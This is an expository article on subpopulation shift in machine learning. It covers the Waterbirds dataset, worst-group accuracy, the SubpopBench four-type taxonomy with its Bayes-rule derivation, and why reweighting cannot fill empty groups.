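# Types of subpopulation shift and the benchmark suites that compare group robustness methods

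## Groups, subpopulation shift and worst-group accuracy

Subpopulation shift is a change in the proportions of a dataset's subgroups between a machine-learning model's training data and the data it is later tested or used on. The subgroups themselves stay the same. A classifier with an excellent average score can still do badly after such a shift, because an average over the training mix gives rare subgroups little weight. Researchers have proposed several frameworks for sorting these shifts into types, and have built benchmark suites that run many training methods on many datasets, partly to find out which methods help against which type.

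The standard example is Waterbirds, a bird classification dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Its images show birds cropped from photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. A model must classify each bird as a waterbird (such as a puffin or mallard) or a landbird (any species that is neither seabird nor waterfowl). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or lake, and 95% of the landbirds appear in front of a forest. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on water and on land.

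The *class*, or label, is what the model must predict, here landbird or waterbird. An *attribute* is a property of the input other than the class, here the background. A *group* is the set of examples with the same class and attribute, so two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) and *ExMap* (2024) give the same training counts; the test counts come from *ExMap*.

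| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |

*Group labels* are annotations that record each example's attribute, and therefore its group. Waterbirds needed no extra annotation because the people who built the dataset chose every background. For other datasets, group labels can be expensive to collect. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier for toxic online comments, where annotators would have to mark every demographic identity that each comment mentions.

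### How a high average hides a failing group

The ordinary way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the parameters θ that make the average loss over all n training examples as small as possible:

J(θ) = (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(x_i, y_i; θ)

Here ℓ is a number that grows as the prediction for example i gets worse. Every example counts equally in this sum, so larger groups count for more. The average equals a weighted sum of the four group averages, where the weights are the shares in the table, so waterbirds on land get 1.2% of the total weight.

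Suppose a rule ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" when the background is water and "landbird" when it is land. It is right for 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95.0%), but wrong for every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. On the test set, where the background carries no information about the bird, the same rule is 50% accurate.

Trained networks do better than that, but they err in the same direction. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds with ERM, it reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% on its worst group. Their average weights each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set, so it estimates accuracy on new data with the same mix of groups. A 40% error rate on waterbirds on land would lower this average by less than half a point. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background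 Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, measured 93.6% on average and 74.9% on the worst group for ERM with the same type of network.

In the 2019 experiment, the network trained with ERM classified all the training images correctly, including the 56 rare ones, but it did not learn a rule that worked on new images of the same kind.

*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) provides more direct evidence that the background causes the errors. It reports a test on 1,000 Waterbirds images with the foreground masked out. The trained model correctly classified 90.6% and 97.3% of the images in the two groups where bird and background agree, but only 30.3% and 34.5% in the two groups where they disagree. The masks came from the model's own segmentation, so parts of some birds may have remained visible, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

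Large pretrained models also have this weakness, even without training on Waterbirds. Roder and Schweighofer prompted Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images and text, to ignore the background. It scored 86.5% overall and 70.6% on its worst group. CLIP, an older model that matches images to captions, scored 60.0% overall and 31.5% on its worst group.

### The mixture definition and the worst-group objective

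Write P_g for the distribution of examples within group g. The training data are then a mixture of the group distributions, and the test data are another mixture of the same ones:

P_train = Σ_g α_g P_g  and  P_test = Σ_g β_g P_g

The weights α_g and β_g are non-negative, and each set sums to one. Subpopulation shift means that β differs from α. For Waterbirds, in the order of the table, α is (0.730, 0.038, 0.012, 0.220) and β is (0.389, 0.389, 0.111, 0.111). The definition assumes that each P_g is the same in training and test, a condition that *ProME* (2026) states explicitly. If the test pictures of waterbirds on land were taken with a blurrier camera, P_g for that group would change, and the mixture formula would no longer describe the problem.

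How much harm does a given shift do? Let L_g(θ) be the expected loss of the model on group g. The test loss minus the training loss is

Σ_g (β_g − α_g) L_g(θ)

so, as the analysis in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) brings out, the damage depends on how far the proportions move, how much the group losses differ, and whether the movement is towards the groups with high loss. A model that is equally good on all groups has nothing to fear from any β. The background-only rule is the opposite case. Its error is 1 on two groups and 0 on the other two, and when the weight of the two bad groups goes from 5% to 50%, its error rate rises by 45 percentage points.

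If developers knew β in advance they could reweight the training data to match it. Usually they do not. The cautious response is to look for the model whose loss is smallest under the least favourable β, and this is the objective that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, adopt from Sagawa and colleagues for SubpopBench, their suite of 12 datasets and 20 methods:

min over θ of [ max over β of Σ_g β_g L_g(θ) ]

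For a fixed model, the test loss is an average of the group losses weighted by β, so it cannot exceed the loss of the worst group. It equals that loss when β puts all its weight on the worst group. The inner maximum is therefore max_g L_g(θ), and guarding against every possible β means minimizing the loss of the worst group. In linear programming terms, the optimum lies at a vertex, which here is a test set containing a single group. GroupDRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, minimizes the worst-group loss on the training data.

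The worst-group objective is deliberately pessimistic. Few people will deploy a bird classifier where every bird is a waterbird in a forest. Sagawa and colleagues defend the objective as a compromise, because protecting against every distribution within some distance of the training data can produce models tuned to even less plausible worst cases. However, the objective protects only groups that someone has defined, so a model could be equally accurate across backgrounds and still fail on juvenile birds, for example.

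*Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy on any single group of the test set. It has become the main measure in this field, but it depends on the examples of one group, which may be few. The Waterbirds test set was balanced partly for this reason. With the 95-to-5 split of the training data, only about 64 of the 1,284 test waterbirds would have stood on land, and an accuracy near 60% would have had a standard error of about six points. The balanced test set has 642 such images, which reduces the standard error to about two points.

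Worst-group accuracy also depends on the number of groups. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) calculates this number by multiplying the number of classes by the number of values of every attribute, so two classes and three yes-or-no attributes make 16 groups. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) shows that adding groups can only lower the score, because a single hard group is enough to bring it down. A worst-group accuracy of 60% over four groups is therefore not directly comparable to one of 60% over 16.

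An alternative is adjusted accuracy, the accuracy on a test set with equal numbers from every group. In the experiments of *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026), it tends to rise and fall with worst-group accuracy. It is a less strict measure, though, since the background-only bird rule has an adjusted accuracy of 50% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

### Familiar groups and unfamiliar sources

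*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, distinguishes subpopulation shift from *domain generalization* by whether the test domains appear in the training data. A domain can be a hospital, a camera, a region or a demographic group. In domain generalization, none of the test domains appear in training, whereas in subpopulation shift they all do, and only their proportions differ.

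Camelyon17, a dataset of lymph-node tissue in the WILDS benchmark, tests domain generalization. The model has to detect tumours in small image patches from a hospital that is not in the training set, and hospitals differ in how they stain and scan their slides. A model trained with empirical risk minimization (ERM) reached 93.2% accuracy on held-out patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% on patches from the new hospital.

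CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or not, is an example of subpopulation shift. Comments that mention Muslims, Christians, women or Black people, among other identities, appear in both the training and test data, but some of these groups are rare. Average accuracy was 92.2%, but worst-group accuracy was 56.0%.

The distinction matters in practice because a developer can give a group more weight only if the training data contain it. The CivilComments training set includes the scarce comments, and GroupDRO, which does roughly this kind of weighting, raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. The Camelyon17 training set has no examples from the new hospital, and the same method scored 68.4%, slightly below ERM. In the mixture formula, an unfamiliar source is a component with α_g = 0 and β_g > 0. Its loss may be the largest of all, but it cannot be estimated from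 the training set.

Some real problems fall between domain generalization and subpopulation shift. Koh and colleagues note that a test domain might be present in training at a very low frequency, and they class some of their own datasets as hybrids. In one dataset of satellite images, the test years are new but the world regions are not. Yang and colleagues also include overlapping cases. They count attributes that are entirely missing from the training data as a type of subpopulation shift, which the stricter WILDS definition would exclude.

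### Why one low score can have several causes

A low worst-group accuracy shows that a model does badly on some group, but not why. According to the proportions in Hill and colleagues, 98.4% of the Waterbirds training images with a land background show a landbird, so the background alone is strong evidence for the wrong answer when a waterbird stands on land. But landbirds also make up 76.8% of the whole training set, so even a model that ignored backgrounds could favour "landbird" in doubtful cases. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, observed that the datasets commonly used to measure worst-group accuracy have substantial imbalances, and that simply balancing the classes or the groups matched the specialised methods of the time. Some of the difficulty attributed to misleading attributes may therefore have come from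 having too few examples of some classes or groups.

Different causes of low worst-group accuracy can call for different remedies. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, ERM does badly on both CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays with classes and patient groups of unequal size, and Living17, a set of animal photographs whose test subclasses do not occur in training. Its worst-group accuracy is 41.7% on CheXpert and 27.7% on Living17. Deep feature reweighting, a popular remedy, keeps the network that ERM produced and retrains only its final layer on balanced data. This raised worst-group accuracy to 75.8% on CheXpert but not on Living17, where it was 26.3%.

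Roder and Schweighofer's comparison is even cleaner, because the pictures and the test set stay the same. With the full Waterbirds training set, deep feature reweighting raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 90.7%. They then deleted the 240 training images in which bird and background disagree. ERM fell to 33.4% and deep feature reweighting to 15.1%, because no mismatched images remained for balancing the groups. Creating the missing combinations worked in that setting. Roder and Schweighofer's own method, which pastes birds onto other backgrounds, beat the next-best one by 13.1 points. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) passed 90% under the same condition with the help of synthetic images.

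A method's success on one dataset is weak evidence about its success on another without knowing what kind of shift each contains. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that even benchmarks that supposedly test the same thing disagree substantially, with the best methods on one performing poorly on another. The framework behind SubpopBench divides subpopulation shift by possible cause into spurious correlation, attribute imbalance, class imbalance and attribute generalization.

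## The four basic types of subpopulation shift

Yang and colleagues use Bayes' rule to define their four types of shift. They write the probability a classifier should give to a class as a product of three factors, then ask which factor a skewed training set distorts. Tang, Tao and colleagues (2022) introduced this factorization in *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification* to explain why image classifiers do badly on unusual members of a class even when all classes have the same number of images.

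### From Bayes' rule to three factors

Let y be the class and x the input. Bayes' rule gives

P(y|x) = P(x|y) · P(y) / P(x)

The next step assumes that two things together describe x completely: its attributes a and its *core features*, the part of the input that indicates the class in training and test alike. In a bird photograph, the shape of the bill is a core feature and the background is an attribute. Replacing x by the pair (core, a) gives

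P(y|x) = P(core, a|y) · P(y) / P(core, a)

By the chain rule of probability, P(core, a|y) = P(core|y) · P(a|y, core), and P(core, a) = P(core) · P(a|core). Substituting both and regrouping gives

P(y|x) = [P(core|y) / P(core)] · [P(a|y, core) / P(a|core)] · P(y)

The first factor, the core term, measures how much the core features raise or lower the probability of class y. The attribute term is the ratio of how often the attribute occurs in class y to how often it occurs in general, among inputs with the same core features. If the ratio is above 1, the attribute is evidence for y. The class term P(y) is the share of class y in the data.

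With two classes, odds are easier to work with. Dividing the formula for class 1 by the formula for class 0 cancels both denominators:

P(1|x) / P(0|x) = [P(core|1) / P(core|0)] · [P(a|1, core) / P(a|0, core)] · [P(1) / P(0)]

Suppose the core features of some bird are four times as common among waterbirds as among landbirds. If the classes are equally large and the background carries no information, the last two ratios are 1, so the odds of "waterbird" are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If a training set changes either of those ratios, the probability changes for the same bird.

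All of this describes an ideal classifier that has learned the training distribution exactly. Real networks only approximate it, and for one of the four types, this imperfect approximation explains the shift's entire effect.

### What the decomposition assumes

Strictly speaking, the core term changes whenever the class proportions change, because its denominator, P(core), depends on them. Yang and colleagues nevertheless treat the term as equal in training and test, so that only the attribute and class terms need attention. Suppose webbed feet are visible on 80% of waterbirds and, because of misleading angles, seem visible on 20% of landbirds. With equal classes, P(core) is 50% and the core term for waterbirds is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. If waterbirds make up 90% of the data, P(core) is 74% and the term drops to 1.08, even though the percentages within each class are the same. Tang and colleagues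 explicitly assume only that P(core|y) stays the same, which is enough for the odds formula because P(core) cancels.

Even the narrower assumption that P(core|y) stays constant can fail. The mixture definition of subpopulation shift keeps the distribution within each group fixed, but P(core|y) is an average over all the groups in a class, so it changes if the groups' core features differ and their proportions change. For example, a sign on chest X-rays might be visible in 90% of men with some disease and 60% of women with it. If men are 90% of the sick patients in the training set, the sign appears in 87% of the sick patients. In a test set with equal numbers of sick men and women, it appears in 75%. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) lists differences in how a class manifests across subgroups as a kind of bias distinct from spurious correlation, but the four-type framework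 has no separate category for it.

The other assumption is that when an input has several attributes, they are independent of one another given the core features, both within each class and across all classes combined. Yang and colleagues need this because they write the attribute term as a product with one ratio per attribute, P(a_i|y, core) / P(a_i|core). Tang and colleagues explicitly avoid any independence assumption, and the three-factor formula doesn't need one.

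The two halves of this requirement conflict when two attributes both correlate with the class. In an example with two equally large classes and uninformative core features, two attributes each match the class 90% of the time, independently within each class. Both attributes point to class 1 in 81% of the class 1 examples and 1% of the class 0 examples, or 41% of all examples. The correct attribute term is 0.81/0.41 = 1.98, which gives class 1 a probability of 99%. Multiplying the two separate ratios instead gives (0.9/0.5)² = 3.24, and a probability of 162%. The odds formula avoids this error because it needs independence only within each class. Each attribute multiplies the odds by 9, which gives odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of 99%.

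Attributes can also fail to be independent within a class. If every hospital has its own scanner, hospital and scanner carry the same information, and counting both turns a ratio of 9 to 1 into 81 to 1. This matters little in SubpopBench because Yang and colleagues consider a single attribute per dataset, and for chest X-rays they merge race and gender into one attribute with six values. They call this restriction a limitation, citing earlier evidence that a model that relies less on one spurious attribute may rely more on another. In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) built a dataset with two independent spurious attributes to study this problem, and they point out that robustness to one does not ensure robustness to both.

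### Spurious correlation and class imbalance

The table gives an invented training set of 1,000 bird images for each of the four types, together with a test set that has equal numbers in all groups.

| Dataset | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 |
| Attribute imbalance | 450 | 50 | 450 | 50 |
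| Class imbalance | 450 | 450 | 50 | 50 |
| Attribute generalization | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Test set | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

*Spurious correlation* means that an attribute is correlated with a class in the training data but not in the test data. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, P_train(a|y, core) ≫ P_train(a|core), while the corresponding test probabilities are equal.

Consider a waterbird on land whose core features favour "waterbird" by 4 to 1, and assume that within each class the background is unrelated to the core features. In the first training set, 10% of the waterbirds and 90% of the landbirds are on land, so the attribute ratio is 1 to 9. The classes are equally large, so the class ratio is 1. The odds are

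4 × (1/9) × 1 = 4/9

and the probability of "waterbird" is 4/13, or 31%. The ideal classifier for this training set answers "landbird", even though the bird itself is better evidence for "waterbird". It would take core evidence stronger than 9 to 1 to reverse the answer. On a water background the same bird would get odds of 36 to 1, or 97%. The classifier has made no mistake about its training data, where most birds like this one, photographed on land, really are landbirds. The error only appears in the test set, where the background has stopped being informative and the right probability is 80% on either background.

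The "≫" in the definition can't always be taken literally, because the attribute term has an upper limit. P(a|core) is at least P(y|core) · P(a|y, core), so the attribute term is at most 1/P(y|core). If the core features already give a class a probability of 80%, its attribute term can't exceed 1.25, which is not much greater than 1. In the example, the term for "waterbird" on a water background is only 0.9/0.74 ≈ 1.2, yet the background raises the odds of "waterbird" ninefold. The definition works better as a comparison between classes, as in the odds formula.

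*Class imbalance* means that some classes are much rarer than others in training (P_train(y) ≫ P_train(y′)) but all classes are equally common in the test set. In the class-imbalance row of the table, landbirds outnumber waterbirds 9 to 1 on both backgrounds. The attribute ratio is 1 and the class ratio is 1/9, so the odds for the same bird are again 4/9, a probability of 31%.

The number is the same, but different groups do worse. This second table shows the probability that the ideal classifier gives to the correct class for birds whose core features favour that class by 4 to 1.

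| Training set | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 97% | 31% | 31% | 97% |
| Attribute imbalance | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Class imbalance | 97% | 97% | 31% | 31% |
| Attribute generalization | 80% | undefined | 80% | undefined |

Spurious correlation harms one group in each class, while class imbalance harms every group in the rare class. Class imbalance is also easier to diagnose because, as Tang and colleagues observe, anyone with the training labels can calculate P(y) and adjust for it, whereas attributes are often unrecorded.

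Real datasets mix the types. Waterbirds has both a misleading background and unequal classes, and the odds formula separates their effects. Among training images with land backgrounds, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 62 to 1, which is the product of a factor of about 19 from the background and about 3.3 from the class sizes.

### Why a rare attribute need not bias the prediction

*Attribute imbalance* means that some attribute values are much rarer than others in training but not in test. Yang and colleagues write this as P_train(a|y, core) ≫ P_train(a′|y, core), with the two probabilities equal in the test set, and they assume no class imbalance. In the example, 90% of the landbirds and 90% of the waterbirds are on land.

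As a consequence, according to their table of definitions, the attribute term is much larger for the common value a than for the rare value a′, so P(y|core, a) ≫ P(y|core, a′). The model would then be less confident about inputs with the rare attribute.

This does not follow, because the definition compares only the numerators of two attribute terms. If an attribute is equally rare in every class, the denominator is as small as the numerator, so the term equals 1. The term is 0.9/0.9 for land and 0.1/0.1 for water, and with one water image in a thousand it would be 0.001/0.001. This is why every entry in the attribute-imbalance row of the second table is 80%.

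More generally, the stated consequence can't hold for every class. A rare attribute can't make an ideal classifier less confident in all the classes at once, because the class probabilities for any input sum to one. If a water background lowered the probability of "landbird", it would have to raise the probability of "waterbird".

Yang and colleagues come close to this conclusion just before they define the four types. They say that an attribute independent of the class is "benign", with a ratio of 1, and that only attributes that depend on the label affect the attribute term. Pure attribute imbalance, as in the example, involves only a benign attribute, so by their account it drops out of the formula.

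An example from Tang and colleagues suggests how the stronger claim got in. Most doves have white feathers, they explain, so a brown dove gets a lower probability of being a dove. But they make this conditional on brown being rarer among doves *than in other classes*. For example, a dataset might contain 450 white doves, 50 brown doves, and 250 white and 250 brown birds of other kinds. If a bird's core features favour "dove" by 4 to 1, brown feathers multiply the odds by 0.1/0.5, which gives 0.8 to 1, or 44%. White feathers multiply them by 0.9/0.5, which gives 7.2 to 1, or 88%. If the other birds were also 90% white, the probability would be 80% for both colours. The brown dove gets a lower probability because brown feathers are evidence for other birds, which is a spurious correlation, although an asymmetric one.

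Taken literally, the inequality for attribute imbalance also holds in the standard example of spurious correlation. In the spurious correlation table, 90% of the landbirds are on land and 10% on water, and the proportions are reversed for waterbirds, so one background is nine times as common as the other within each class. Comparing the attribute's distribution across classes separates the two types. If the distribution is skewed in the same way in every class, there is attribute imbalance without spurious correlation. If it differs between classes in training but not in test, there is a spurious correlation, possibly alongside other types of shift.

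Later authors draw the line between attribute imbalance and spurious correlation in different places. Ghaznavi and colleagues describe attribute imbalance as under-representation of an attribute that may not reliably predict the label, which is close to the pure case. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) separates spurious correlations from "rare subpopulations" that occur without one. In *Mind the GAP*, Rudner, Zhang and colleagues (2024) say that they follow the taxonomy of Yang and colleagues, but they define an "attribute shift" as any change between training and test in the distribution of an attribute for a given label. Under that definition, every spurious correlation in the tables above is also an attribute shift. The ambiguity also affects how datasets are classified. Yang and colleagues list MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, under attribute imbalance alone, but they describe its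 attribute, negation, as highly correlated with one of the labels.

Does the argument depend on the core features looking the same for every attribute value? It does not. Write the posterior as

P(y|core, a) ∝ P(core|y, a) · P(y|a)

The first factor describes a single group, and by definition subpopulation shift does not change it. Under pure attribute imbalance, the second factor is also the same in training and test, because the attribute is independent of the class in both. The ideal prediction therefore does not depend on how rare the attribute is, even if the disease looks different in men and women.

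The one exception arises when the input does not reveal the attribute. If nothing in an X-ray indicated the patient's sex, the ideal classifier would have to average over men and women in their training proportions. In the earlier example, the sign is missing in 13% of sick patients in the training set and 25% in the balanced test set. A classifier fitted to the training set would therefore treat a missing sign as stronger evidence of health than it is in the test set, and most of the resulting errors would affect sick women. The framework's assumption that every input consists of core features and visible attributes rules this case out.

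### How attribute imbalance does its damage

In practice, a rare attribute can hurt performance. If it cannot bias an ideal classifier, the harm must come from the difficulty of learning from few examples.

With unlimited data, the harm disappears in a simple model too. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* analyses a linear classifier whose input has a core part and an attribute part. The core part is normally distributed around a value that depends on the class, and the attribute part around a value that depends on the attribute. The paper derives the best classifier for any mix of the four groups and calculates its accuracy on a balanced test set. When the classes are equal in size and the attribute is unrelated to the class, the best classifier puts no weight on the attribute part. Its accuracy in every group is Φ(√m), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution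 and m measures how well the core part separates the classes. For m = 2, the value in the paper's main example, this is 92.1%, the same accuracy the paper reports for perfectly balanced training data. Mixes of 450/50/450/50 and even 499/1/499/1 would therefore do as well as 250/250/250/250.

The same work trained real networks on 343 different mixes of group proportions for each of four image and text datasets. Many imbalanced mixes gave adjusted accuracy close to that of the balanced mix, and some gave higher. However, every proportion was between 12.5% and 87.5%, so the experiments did not cover attributes that are very rare within a class.

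With limited data, the important question is whether examples with the common attribute also teach the model about the rare one. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, express this with a scaling law for the error on group g:

error_g ≈ σ_g² · n_g^(−p) + τ_g² · n^(−q) + δ_g

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group, n is the number from all groups, and δ_g is an error that no amount of data removes. Their groups are defined by an attribute alone, such as animals or vehicles. If the attribute is irrelevant to the task and the model correctly ignores it, σ_g is zero. The error then depends only on the total number of examples, so the attribute's rarity doesn't increase it. If the model has to learn each group separately, τ_g is zero and examples from other groups don't help.

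One of their experiments is a clean case of attribute imbalance. The model classifies objects as moving by air (birds and planes) or by land (horses and cars), and the attribute is whether the object is an animal or a vehicle. The classes are balanced within both groups. The fitted τ for animals is practically zero and the exponent p is 0.47, so cutting the number of animals from 5,000 to 1,000 would multiply their error by 5^0.47, or about 2.1. It makes sense that pictures of planes and cars teach a network little about birds and horses. In another task, predicting high incomes from census data with men and women as the groups, the fitted exponent for women is 0.018, and the same fivefold cut would increase the first term by only about 3%. Rolf and colleagues warn that their estimates are variable and should not be read too literally, but the difference between the two tasks is large.

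Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, show the contrast within a single dataset. They trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones, using red and green digits, then fine-tuned it on datasets of constant size in which the share of one subgroup ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. When they varied the share of red digits, accuracy on red and green digits hardly changed. When they varied the share of digits above five, accuracy fell sharply on whichever subgroup had become rare. Both attributes had the same class proportions, initial accuracy and initial frequency, so neither a spurious correlation nor class imbalance can explain the difference. A network doesn't need colour to recognize an even number, but it can't learn what a 6 or an 8 looks like from pictures of 2 and 4.

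Their explanation is that a subgroup's share matters to the extent that the network represents the subgroups differently. They measured this with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. Suppose that, within each class, this distance between the subgroups' internal representations is at most ε. If two models share a representation and differ only in the last layer, then for each subgroup

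|change in subgroup accuracy| ≤ 2ε + |change in overall accuracy|

This guarantee is weak, because the measured distance between low and high digits was 0.17, which would allow a change of 34 points. The correlations in the experiments are more useful. Across medical images and online comments, greater separation between subgroups correlated with greater sensitivity to their shares. The relationship also held for whole networks trained from scratch, though the correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. Training a network to separate the subgroups less also made it less sensitive, although both changes were small.

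Results for real attributes are hard to predict from rarity alone. A chest X-ray model did equally well on old patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had never trained on that source. Patients with support devices made up under 20% of the X-ray model's original training data, yet adding more of them to the fine-tuning data did not reduce the loss on these patients. With two large pretrained radiology models, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, but balancing by imaging procedure or view raised mean subgroup accuracy by about three points. The main question in attribute imbalance is thus whether the class looks different when the attribute is rare, which is also the situation that breaks the assumption of a stable P(core|y).

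This account also fits a pattern in the experiments of Yang and colleagues. Rebalancing only the final classification layer helped under spurious correlation and class imbalance but had no effect under attribute imbalance. In the first two shifts, the ideal prediction itself is biased, and rebalancing can undo the bias.

### Three kinds of attribute generalization

*Attribute generalization* is the case where some of the counts are zero. Yang and colleagues define it by P_train(a|y, core) = 0 for some attributes that have a positive probability in the test set. The label covers three different problems. They describe the attributes as totally missing from training, but the formula is conditional on the class, so it also covers an attribute that occurs in training with one class but never with another. In practice, they also apply the label to datasets whose test images show new kinds of animal.

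**An unseen attribute value.** In the 500/0/500/0 table, no training image has a water background. The formula is undefined for such an image, because P(core, water) is zero and the posterior is 0/0. The training data are consistent with the right answer but provide no evidence for it. A network will still produce an output, and whether it is right depends on whether its learned features respond to the background. This is the limiting case of attribute imbalance, and Alloula and colleagues tested it directly in their experiments at a share of 0%. Their digit classifier generalized to a colour missing from its fine-tuning data but failed on digits missing from it.

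**An unseen combination of seen values** is the limiting case of a spurious correlation. Suppose that the training set has 250 landbirds on land, 250 landbirds on water, no waterbirds on land and 500 waterbirds on water. It includes every class and every background, but all its images on land show landbirds, so the attribute ratio for a waterbird on land is zero. Unless the core features leave no room for doubt, the ideal classifier gives "waterbird" a probability of zero on land, even when those features favor it by a million to one. The ideal prediction is therefore defined but wrong, whereas with an unseen value it is undefined.

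Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, study this second problem separately, under the name of compositional shift. Their definition requires the test set to contain new combinations and forbids new individual values. They prove that a model can recover the missing group if the data have an additive structure, in which the class and the background each contribute their own term to the logarithm of the probability of an image. In that case, up to a constant,

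log p(x | waterbird, land) = log p(x | landbird, land) − log p(x | landbird, water) + log p(x | waterbird, water)

The first two terms on the right capture how a picture changes when its background changes from water to land. The training data show this change for landbirds, and under the additive assumption it is the same for waterbirds. The assumption is plausible for Waterbirds, whose makers pasted the birds onto the backgrounds, but less plausible for photographs from nature, where a duck on water is swimming and a duck on land is standing.

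**An unseen subclass** appears in the test set but not in the training set. For example, a training set might represent waterbirds only by ducks and landbirds only by sparrows, while the test set has puffins and woodpeckers. Living17, a SubpopBench dataset, has this kind of shift. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) also uses missing subclasses as its example of training data that fail to cover the test data.

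Calling the subclass an attribute is a stretch. Knowing that a bird is a puffin tells you it is a waterbird, in the test set as elsewhere, whereas the attributes in the other types of shift carry no information about the class at test time. There is also no missing combination of class and attribute, since no puffin is a landbird. The appearance of the class itself changes, so P(core|y) changes, and the model must have learned features that ducks and puffins share. Teaching a network to ignore backgrounds does not obviously help with this.

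### Total correlation or missing groups?

The table 500/0/0/500, with all landbirds on land and all waterbirds on water, seems to belong to two types. Class and background are perfectly correlated, so it is the extreme case of 450/50/50/450. Two of the four test groups are also absent from training, so the test set includes unseen combinations.

Both descriptions are correct under the definitions of Yang and colleagues. The second is more useful because it captures what changes when the last mismatched images disappear. As long as at least one remains, classifying by background makes at least one training error, while classifying by bird makes none. At 500/0/0/500, neither makes any, so the images and labels no longer indicate whether the task is to classify birds or backgrounds. Choosing between them requires outside information, such as features from earlier training, annotations of where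 the bird is, or artificial images of the missing groups.

This table is also harder than one with a single missing group. The recovery that Mahajan and colleagues describe needs three groups, because at least one class must appear on both backgrounds. With only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, class and background always change together. Any weighted combination of the two groups therefore gives "waterbird" and "water" the same weight, so it cannot represent a waterbird on land. Mahajan and colleagues prove that the additive assumption alone does not allow extrapolation to groups that such combinations cannot reach, so two diagonal groups are not enough.

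### Why reweighting cannot fill an empty group

Reweighting multiplies the loss of each training example by β_g/α_g, the share of its group in the test set divided by its share in the training set. In the 450/50/50/450 table, with a balanced test set, examples in the two rare groups get a weight of 0.25/0.05 = 5 and the others get 0.56. The weighted training loss then has the same expected value as the test loss. In the earlier calculation, reweighting removes the factor of 1/9 and restores the probability of 80%.

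Reweighting adds noise because a few examples now count for a great deal. Rolf and colleagues note that the weighted loss remains unbiased but can have high variance when a group is severely under-represented. The effective sample size, commonly approximated as (Σw)²/Σw², falls quickly as the groups become more imbalanced. The 1,000 weighted images in the 450/50/50/450 table are worth about 360 equally weighted ones. At 499/1/1/499, the two mismatched images get a weight of 250 each, and the whole training set is worth about eight equally weighted images.

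At 500/0/0/500 the weight would be 0.25/0, and there is no example to apply it to. Fang and colleagues prove more generally that when the test distribution covers inputs that the training distribution does not, the reweighted loss is smaller than the true test loss for every classifier, because it leaves out the loss on the uncovered inputs. In the example with no water backgrounds, reweighting captures only the half of the test loss that comes from land. Two classifiers that agree on land and give opposite answers on water have the same reweighted loss, so minimizing it cannot favour the better one. GroupDRO has the same limitation.

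A reweighted classifier can still work on an empty group, but it may also fail. Fang and colleagues illustrate both outcomes with points of two colours in a grid of four squares, where the training data cover only the two squares on the left. In one arrangement of the colours, the boundary learned on the left is also correct on the right, and reweighting works well. In the other arrangement, it fails completely. The difference depends on whether the learned rule happens to extend to the region without data, and not on the weights. Their remedy takes a small validation sample from the test distribution, identifies the examples that lie outside the training data, and adds them to the training set so that the missing region is no longer empty.

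## Other ways of dividing distribution shift

Two years before SubpopBench, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, proposed a scheme with three types. They start from a model of how data arise. Hidden factors determine both the input x and its attributes, and the class is simply one of the attributes. Averaging over the hidden factors gives

p(x, y¹, …, y^K) = p(y¹, …, y^K) · p(x | y¹, …, y^K)

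where y¹ to y^K are the attributes, including the class. Only the first factor changes between training and test. The second, which describes what inputs with given attributes look like, stays the same. This is the mixture definition of subpopulation shift in other symbols, with one group for every combination of attributes. In the test set, all combinations are equally common.

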